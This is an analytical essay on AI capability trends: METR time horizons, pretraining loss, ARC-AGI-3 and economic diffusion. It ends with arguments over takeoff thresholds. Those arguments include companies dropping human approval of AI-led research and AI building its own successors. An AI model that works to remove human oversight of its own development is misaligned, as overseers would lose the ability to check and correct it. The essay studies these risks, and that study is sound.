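If a test has 100 questions of 20 steps each, and an answer counts only when every step is right, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per step has learned a lot, but its score rises only from zero to about one. When it improves from 90% to 99%, its score rises from 12 to 82. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong and found steady improvement. Most of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also made an ability seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

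But the leap can be real for the person using the model. A company that needs all 20 steps done correctly can't do much with a system that succeeds 12% of the time, but may hand over the whole job to one that succeeds 82% of the time. The success rate therefore still matters, even though the scoring explains why it rises so sharply. Raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% is also a bigger improvement than it may seem, since it removes nine-tenths of the mistakes.

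Later work found that scoring can't explain every case, so at least some abilities do seem to appear only past a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du et al., 2024) compared models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then they improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

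A rise in capability is less alarming if developers can predict when it will start. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the rise appear in less capable models. In some cases, this let them predict the rise for models trained with up to four times as much compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that is about ten months' warning. The method works only for tasks that somebody has thought of testing.

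### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids part of the scoring problem because it has no maximum. METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next steps: each model attempts each task about eight times, and a fitted curve then predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the time people needed. One way to write the curve is

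p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. METR also publishes a stricter horizon for 80% success in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR's first estimate, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time has shortened along the way. The middle two rows come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates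 from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*:

| Period | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| 2024 | about 6 months |
| January to August 2025 | about 4.5 months |
| November 2026 estimate | about 3.6 months |

AI time horizons doubled five times in 20 months, from 50 minutes to 27 hours. At the old pace this would have taken 35 months, so AI is about 15 months ahead of the earlier trend. This lead built up over many models. Progress has clearly sped up, but the lead is much smaller than a jump of three years, let alone ten. Greenblatt had thought a jump possible in 2025, with horizons of around eight hours by August, because developers were putting much more compute into reinforcement learning. Progress did accelerate, but without any very large jumps.

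Part of a bend like this could come from how METR converts human time into difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This would have made progress look faster while models were moving through the two-to-30-minute range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above that range, so the faster doubling since then needs another explanation.

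Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. However, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the slope. Changing the tasks made little difference in January, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set and most results fell within the old margins of error.

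The trend may tell us less about work that a computer can't check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The paper also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend. Some of the gap may arise because Naam uses horizons that others calculated from a different index of benchmark scores. But a factor of 30 is hard to explain that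 way, and it is a good reason not to assume that "27 hours" applies to ordinary jobs.

### One bend or several

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, also shows a bend. Epoch AI found that the index's growth sped up by 90% around April 2024 and that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% around October 2024, roughly when developers began training "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought. Epoch AI describes the change as a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast.

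A fourth index, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, so even the best-documented speedup in AI progress does not appear on every kind of test. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

A second acceleration appeared in late 2025. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on the company's own benchmark index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of notes that is still growing, that the two accelerations happened at different companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and neither company sped up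 twice. Anthropic may simply have switched to large-scale reinforcement learning later. Researchers should rule out that explanation before they take the two accelerations as evidence that progress keeps accelerating.

The same points can also fit a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it matched a sudden gain with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. There are too few models on each side of the change to tell whether the trend only steepened, or whether capability jumped and the trend then steepened by less.

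### The fall in pretraining loss

The sharpest change in trend in 2026 was in pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later decline at four to ten times the earlier rate, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

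At the new rate, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November. At the old rate, that would have taken more than five years, so by AI Impacts' measure OpenAI is over four years ahead of the old trend. No other series here departs so far from its past trend. But the gain came over several models, and the old trend may be a poor standard of comparison. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

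gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for both the flat years and the steep one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If we spread the whole improvement since late 2022 evenly, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, and the 2026 rate is about three times that instead of seven. Anthropic's record supports this account to some extent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports METR's reading of it: Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and sped up less clearly afterwards. If OpenAI was catching up, its curve should flatten somewhat once the backlog is used up. If it stays this steep through 2027, catching up will no longer explain it.

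The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely. GPT-4o also divides text into longer tokens than GPT-4 does. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if nobody corrected for this, GPT-4o would look worse than it was. That can't have caused a bend in 2026, but it could have exaggerated one by making the curve look too flat in earlier years.

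Capability did not rise faster when the loss began falling faster in early 2026. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. With the first reasoning models, capability jumped while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, so progress in one respect can hide a change in the other. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits both episodes. It also means that ability does not necessarily rise seven times faster when loss falls seven times faster.

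### ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest rise in any score of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. ARC Prize verified the results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

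Scores from two dates can't show whether this was a jump, though it looks like one. The test did not exist before March, so there is no earlier trend to compare the new score with, and AI Impacts' formula can't be applied. A score capped at 100% also can't rise at a steady rate for long. If an environment takes 20 correct decisions and gives no credit for a partial solution, a model that gets 79% of the decisions right would solve it 0.9% of the time, and one that gets just over 98% right would solve it 70% of the time. That would be real and rapid progress, but it wouldn't require a sudden change in the model.

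The same model's scores on the two setups differed by 30 points, so comparing the March result with the 100% would mix the effect of a better model with that of a more suitable setup. On the standard setup alone, scores rose by about 70 points in eight months, which is consistent with either a jump or a fast, steady climb. Plotting the scores of models released in between by date would help to tell which it was.

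### The "approximate continuity" assumption

Another of the five assumptions behind Shah and colleagues' 2025 approach to AGI safety is "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if the inputs grow very fast. If the assumption holds, developers can find problems in weaker systems and fix them before they build much stronger ones.

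Almost all of the data above plot ability against dates. A proper test would plot it against the compute and research behind each model, but companies mostly keep those secret. Still, the continuity assumption has held up fairly well. No single model has moved the time horizon ahead by several years. Epoch AI found a jump with reasoning models, but it came when developers changed what they used compute for. If gw is right, OpenAI's sudden progress in pretraining also followed an equally sudden change in its inputs. ARC-AGI-3 is the hardest case to reconcile with continuity, but it is only one benchmark, and the assumption is about general ability.

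These cases also show that the assumption offers little comfort when inputs can change abruptly. A company that solves an old training problem, or finds a new use for its chips, can make several years of ordinary progress in months, and the assumption would still hold. Even the steady trend leaves developers little time. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. A developer that tested its safety methods on a model with a 27-hour horizon would have to rely on them a year later for a model with a 270-hour horizon, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. At the pace of 2019 to early 2025, the same growth would have taken almost two years.

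## How advances would reach science and the economy over years

Time horizons that grow tenfold a year would change AI companies quickly but most of the economy more slowly, because an idea usually has to pass through laboratories, factories and offices before anyone benefits from it. This fits Genewein and colleagues' suggestion that large changes would come in one field after another rather than all at once when AGI arrives.

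The order in which advances reach different fields would depend on how quickly each field can test an idea, how much equipment the tests need, and how many people have to agree before anything changes. HAWK's designers could withdraw it a day after Anthropic published the attack because nobody had deployed it. If a billion phones and bank cards had relied on HAWK, replacing it after the same discovery would have taken years.

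Genewein and colleagues call the physical part of the delay the "embodied bottleneck". An AI might propose a new biological mechanism in minutes and then wait months to learn whether it is real, because nobody can simulate a new organism accurately for long.

### Cognitive industrialization

Some large changes would come even if the best systems stopped improving tomorrow, because existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization". The Navier–Stokes run cost OpenAI millions of dollars. If the bill was $5 million and such costs fall fourfold a year, the same run would cost about $5 after ten years. Other work that could become this cheap includes searching existing drugs for new uses, and finding and patching nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Genewein and colleagues expect much of this work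 to become a commodity, as machine-made goods did, that customers can buy from any of several suppliers.

They also describe exceptions. In a contest between hackers and network defenders, last year's model may be useless against this year's, however little it costs. Much useful work may need larger models, and developers may spend new compute on research instead of serving customers. Many jobs also include parts that AI can't do yet. Those parts would become bottlenecks, giving companies a stronger reason to automate them.

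### Marginal returns to intelligence

To analyze such bottlenecks, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task needs. He compares this to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots are little help once it has run out of planes. Similarly, particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so a superintelligence might not do much better until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

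Amodei lists five things that can limit the value of intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems that are too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them later. For example, an AI can't make mice age faster, but it might invent a test on cells that makes the mice unnecessary.

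François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has made a more radical suggestion, discussed in Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, so that at some point further improvement hardly matters. Chess doesn't suggest that this point lies within the human range, since engines kept improving at about the same pace for years after they passed the best players. But Chollet accepts that individual people fall short of the limit, and nobody knows how far beyond them it lies in other fields.

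### From a protein design to a medicine

The value of extra intelligence changes along the way from an idea to its use:

| Step | What better AI can shorten | What still takes time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking a proof | Almost everything | A few hours of computing |
| Laboratory work | Choosing experiments, analysing results | Growing cells, waiting for reactions |
| Clinical trials | Planning, choosing better drugs | Watching what happens to patients |
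| Manufacturing | Designing the process | Building a plant, testing batches |
| Regulation | Preparing and reading documents | Collecting evidence, reaching a decision |
| Adoption | Training staff, adapting software | Winning trust, changing how people work |

Protein design illustrates the early steps. A protein that binds to a chosen target in the body can be the starting point for a drug. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, a task researchers usually give to specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

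A laboratory can compensate for this success rate by testing many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, 20 designs give a 90% chance that at least one binds. Raising the success rate to 100% would save the cost of 19 proteins but very little time. The next steps are slower, because researchers have to find out whether the protein does anything useful in cells and animals. AI can still shorten the gaps between experiments. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes AI agents for analysing and annotating data and coordinating work, tasks that can make a research project take years.

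Clinical trials are harder to speed up. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed. About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI raised that to 30%, the same number of trials would yield three times as many medicines, but no single trial would necessarily finish sooner. AI also needs detailed data from people, especially from small early trials, to design better drugs, so slow trials also delay drug design.

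A much better drug can make its own trial smaller, however. To compare a drug with a placebo, researchers typically need about

n = 16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the usual spread (the standard deviation) of results among patients. At d = 0.2, a weak effect, each group needs 400 patients. At d = 0.6 it needs only 44. This is the statistical basis of Amodei's argument that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

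Safety testing sets a different limit. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, no matter how well the drug works. They also need five years to measure five-year survival, unless an earlier sign, such as a blood test result, reliably predicts it. Amodei thinks a reliable early sign may be the most important missing tool for research on ageing, where a direct test would take decades.

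### Decades of biology in a few years

Amodei estimates that powerful AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls a "compressed 21st century". His "powerful AI" is well above AGI. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks, and its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The estimate rests on a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and better microscopes. Amodei counts perhaps one a year and thinks together they account for more than half of progress in biology. Powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. One reason to think so is that the same few scientists make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Another is that many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune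 system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

Neither reason is conclusive. Successful scientists attract money and good colleagues, and researchers in the 1980s lacked many later tools. Amodei's tenfold figure also assumes that nearly everything else in biology follows from the major discoveries. If major discoveries account for only half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole speeds up 5.5 times, and ten years bring 55 years of progress rather than 100. Even with that assumption, Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

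In 2026 Amodei kept to the assumptions about AI behind this estimate. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the 2024 definition of powerful AI, and in a February interview with Patel he said the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take a year or two. The 5 to 10 years begin only when a system meets the whole definition. Today's models meet parts of it, such as proving unsolved theorems.

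### Weak links

Economists have a similar idea. Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University opens a paper on AI with Amodei's passage about marginal returns. Charles Jones of Stanford uses the term "weak links", after the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Excellent engines could not make up for the failed seal. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's favourite comparison: a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Over that time, the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

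Suppose that a clinic's output depends equally on two tasks, diagnosis (A) and hands-on care (B), and that neither can easily replace the other. With an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.3, output is

Y = (½ · A^(−7/3) + ½ · B^(−7/3))^(−3/7)

If both tasks start at 1, so does output. AI then improves diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Hands-on care | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles | Unchanged | 1.25 |
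| Rises tenfold | Unchanged | 1.34 |
| Becomes unlimited | Unchanged | 1.35 |
| Becomes unlimited | Rises by 10% | 1.48 |
| Becomes unlimited | Doubles | 2.69 |

After the first tenfold gain, further improvements in diagnosis add almost nothing to output, while every 1% improvement in care raises output by 1%. The last row shows what could happen if half the staff had worked on diagnosis and all of those diagnosticians moved to care. The clinic's gain from AI therefore depends partly on whether diagnosticians can become good nurses.

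*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same formula to the whole economy, also with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assign roughly a third of economic activity to cognitive labour. If AI could do that third without limit and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than a fifth. Unlimited software alone, which is about 2% of the US economy, would raise output by under 2%.

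Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with two main settings. In one, AI continues the pattern of past automation, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinity here means that the model breaks down, not that anyone becomes infinitely rich.)

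The paper's historical evidence favours sceptics less than Jones's comparison with computers does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, the US private sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, even if existing machines had improved just as much. Growth came mostly from giving machines more kinds of work, which AGI would also do. But the estimate is fragile because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to tell them how many tasks businesses had automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the advantage of machines over people could shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to almost nothing.

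The weak links that delay AI's benefits may not delay its harms because, as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. A criminal could use an AI that is superhuman only at programming to attack the financial system.

### Models that predict explosive growth

Epoch AI built an economic model that gives a very different forecast. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) contains a feedback loop with three steps:

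1. Investment buys computing power and research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient.
2. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the remaining compute runs "digital workers" that perform them.
3. Digital workers, people and machines produce more output, and investors put part of it into more compute.

Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, describe its results in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). In the standard version, growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do just 30% of economically useful tasks. In a more pessimistic version, investors are uncertain, developers invest too little, and workers who lose their tasks can't move to others. Growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

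GATE has weak links too, but it assumes that tasks can replace each other more easily, equivalent to a σ of about 0.6. At that value, unlimited diagnosis would multiply the clinic's output by 2.9 instead of 1.35. This difference explains only part of the disagreement, since Potlogea and Ho found that much tighter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration. The speed of automation matters at least as much. In GATE, enough compute eventually automates every task, and a digital worker can do physical work without a robot. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), likewise expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, puts more weight on the weak links.

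GATE's standard version is too extreme to serve as a forecast. In it, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, many times the real figure, and the economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They conclude that people should not be confident that explosive growth will happen or that it can't. Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, calls some of its cost assumptions controversial but values the model as a starting point for argument.

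Other estimates are lower. RAND estimated that annual growth would be 3.8 percentage points higher on average (median 2.6) if AI could replace people than if it could only assist them, and treats this difference as an upper bound. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts for the next decade. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect it to add 0.7.

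### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would change the economy quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. Each has its own pace, and the last can take decades. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. Large gains came much later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and changed how people worked. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow AI further.

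Utah's approach to AI prescribing is an example of such caution. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions after the AI issues them through the 500th patient. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

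In the same month, Microsoft reported that its AI diagnosed very hard cases more than twice as accurately as generalist physicians. The gap between that result and an AI prescribing acne cream is good evidence that advances spread slowly. Even a more intelligent model would need 500 patients to pass through the stages. But acne is common, so that might take only weeks, and the next application could start from a record of safe use. For a rare disease, or a drug whose side effects appear after years, the same procedure would take far longer.

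One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI spreads more easily than electric motors did. People can use it on computers they already own, and it can do some of the work of adoption, such as translating a company's old programs into a language that newer tools support. Genewein and colleagues add that companies and countries that adopt a powerful technology tend to displace those that don't. They also describe fully automated corporations, which would have no old organisation to rebuild. These arguments are strongest for work done entirely on computers. A new company still needs permission to sell a drug, and patients can't easily switch to a hospital in another country. Amodei's reply for medicine is that drug development is slow, but doctors and patients generally use a good drug once regulators have approved it.

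Spending on AI is still small compared with the economy, but it is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of the size of the US economy, though some of its customers are abroad. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, as it did in that quarter, the share would be just under 1% a year later. These figures don't measure how much customers benefit from AI.

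National productivity figures are a better measure of the gain, but it is slow to appear in them. If, over five years, AI doubled the output of people who do 5% of an economy's work, productivity would rise by about 5% at most, or one percentage point a year. Ordinary yearly swings can be that large. The effect should appear sooner in data on single occupations. In software, where AI has spread furthest, finished work seems to have increased much less than the amount of code written, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

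### Predictions that could prove false

If progress comes through many separate advances, fields with quick and cheap tests should change years before those that depend on slow experiments. Mathematics and programming have changed first, as expected. This view would be wrong if medicine, manufacturing and construction all accelerated sharply within a year or two of one another, soon after a single advance in AI.

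Cognitive industrialization depends on demand for cheap, older AI abilities. If most customers kept paying for the newest and most expensive models while older ones went unused, falling costs would matter much less than Genewein and colleagues suggest. If most US states let AI prescribe ordinary drugs without a doctor within the next two or three years, the view that AI will spread slowly would look doubtful, at least in medicine.

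Cures would take years to appear, but Amodei's estimate can also be tested earlier, because it implies that the number of major new tools in biology should rise from about one a year to about ten soon after powerful AI arrives. If that number had hardly changed after millions of AI biologists had worked with well-equipped laboratories for five years, it would mean that experiments limit progress more than Amodei believes.

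Data on economic growth could settle some disputes soon but would barely help with others. GATE's standard version predicts that the world economy will grow by about 23% in 2027, and Jones and Tonetti's fast setting predicts growth of about 6% by 2030. Their slow setting is much harder to test, because the next 75 years look the same whether AI eventually automates everything or 3% of tasks always need people.

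## The case for a single decisive threshold, and what would show it

The most precise argument for a decisive threshold is that automating the last few percent of AI research could matter more than automating all the rest, because whoever did it would have a research process that no longer ran at human speed. Most industries would just grow more slowly if people always had to do a few percent of the work. Other arguments for a threshold rely on human evolution, on abilities that AI still lacks, and on the chance that one company gets far ahead.

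### The last human task

Suppose AI makes a share f of research almost instantaneous while people do the rest at their usual speed. Amdahl's law then caps the speed-up at 1/(1 − f), which is 10 times at f = 90% and 100 times at 99%. If AI does everything, people no longer limit the speed.

Whether this happens suddenly depends on how the human share shrinks. Compare a share that falls by ten percentage points a year with one that halves every year:

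| Year | Human share, falling 10 points a year | Greatest speed-up | Human share, halving each year | Greatest speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 2 times | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 25% | 4 times |
| 2 | 30% | 3.3 times | 12.5% | 8 times |
| 3 | 20% | 5 times | 6.3% | 16 times |
| 4 | 10% | 10 times | 3.1% | 32 times |
| 5 | 0% | no limit | 1.6% | 64 times |

If the share of research that still needs humans halves each year, the possible speed-up doubles each year, which is fast but involves no sudden jump. If the share instead falls by a fixed number of percentage points each year, the possible speed-up is smaller for the first four years, and in the fifth humans no longer limit it.

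The available data do not yet show which pattern is right. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) notes that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February and 26% in August. But f is not 26%, because a person still supervises the work Claude leads. The figures also rely on Claude's own ratings. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the level of automation.

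Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research divide research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. AI has taken over less of the decision-making than of the other two. People still set the overall direction and approve the most consequential steps, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. Waiting for a person takes up about 80% of the time in Claude sessions at Anthropic, so by the formula above the sessions could finish five times as fast without it. Research as a whole would speed up less, since a researcher who keeps one session waiting is often busy with another.

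The human share could drop to zero abruptly even if AI improved smoothly, because managers can stop requiring human approval whenever they like. Their incentive to do so also grows as the human share shrinks. Cutting it from 50% to 49% raises the possible speed-up by 2%, while cutting it from 2% to 1% doubles it. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to cut the human share to zero, and report that the companies expect AI to develop its own successors without people in 2027 or 2028.

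But experiments take time too. Suppose that experiments that can't run any faster on the available chips take 5% of the original research time, and tasks that still need people take another 1%. Research can then go at most 16.7 times as fast (1 divided by 0.06). Without the human tasks, it can go at most 20 times as fast. Removing the last human task would therefore speed up research by about a fifth, which is too little to count as a decisive threshold. The argument works only if AI can also keep shortening experiments and training runs, and economists have no good estimate of how far it can.

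The right evidence would be a sharp rise in the pace of research soon after a company handed over the last human tasks, without a matching increase in its chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the speed-up of researchers is already much larger than it looks. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. The reasoning has three steps:

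1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and growth in training compute is the other. To double overall progress without faster growth in compute, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, a two- to threefold gain from researchers alone requires the square of that, or four to nine times as much research labour.
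3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. If a tenfold speed-up came only from making tasks instantaneous, f would already be 90%. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

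The second step assumes that Anthropic's experiments did not also get more compute than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks they probably did, since a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A company needs about 3.5 times as much labour to double progress through labour alone, but only twice as much if it also doubles its research compute. In that case, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, whereas METR had tentatively estimated 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate budget. Tadepalli infers that budget's growth from incentives, which is a good reason to ask Anthropic for the figures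 but a weaker reason to prefer the lower estimate.

### Humans and chimpanzees

A small, gradual change can have an enormous effect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a supplement to their book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, give the example of nuclear fission. If each generation of neutrons is 0.99 times the size of the last, 1,000 neutrons die out within about a thousand generations. If each is 1.01 times the size of the last, they grow to about 21 million after a thousand generations. Adding a little uranium raises the factor smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01.

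The feedback in AI research has a similar break-even point at r = 1. Below it, AI keeps improving but its progress doesn't accelerate, whereas a fission chain reaction dies out. The fission example therefore makes the threshold look sharper than it would be.

Yudkowsky and Soares find better evidence in human evolution. A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, with no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intelligence has at least one threshold of this kind, that AI probably has one too, and that nobody knows how far away it is.

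Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing tools or passing on knowledge, so evolution could leave simple improvements in those abilities unused for millions of years. When conditions changed and the abilities began to matter, they improved quickly. Companies, by contrast, are always trying to make AI useful, so they should find such improvements early and usefulness should rise more smoothly. Christiano does expect jumps in qualities that nobody is trying to improve.

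The reply depends on AI developers overlooking fewer simple improvements than evolution did. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), divides it into two questions. Ngo was about 50% confident that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30% confident that AI developers will always pursue every simple, powerful change. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a comment on the essay, considers the first question settled, since humans did evolve, and argues that the real issue is whether we should expect people to miss such changes. Ngo gives the good example of neural networks, which researchers neglected for years after *Perceptrons*, a book critical of them, appeared in 1969.

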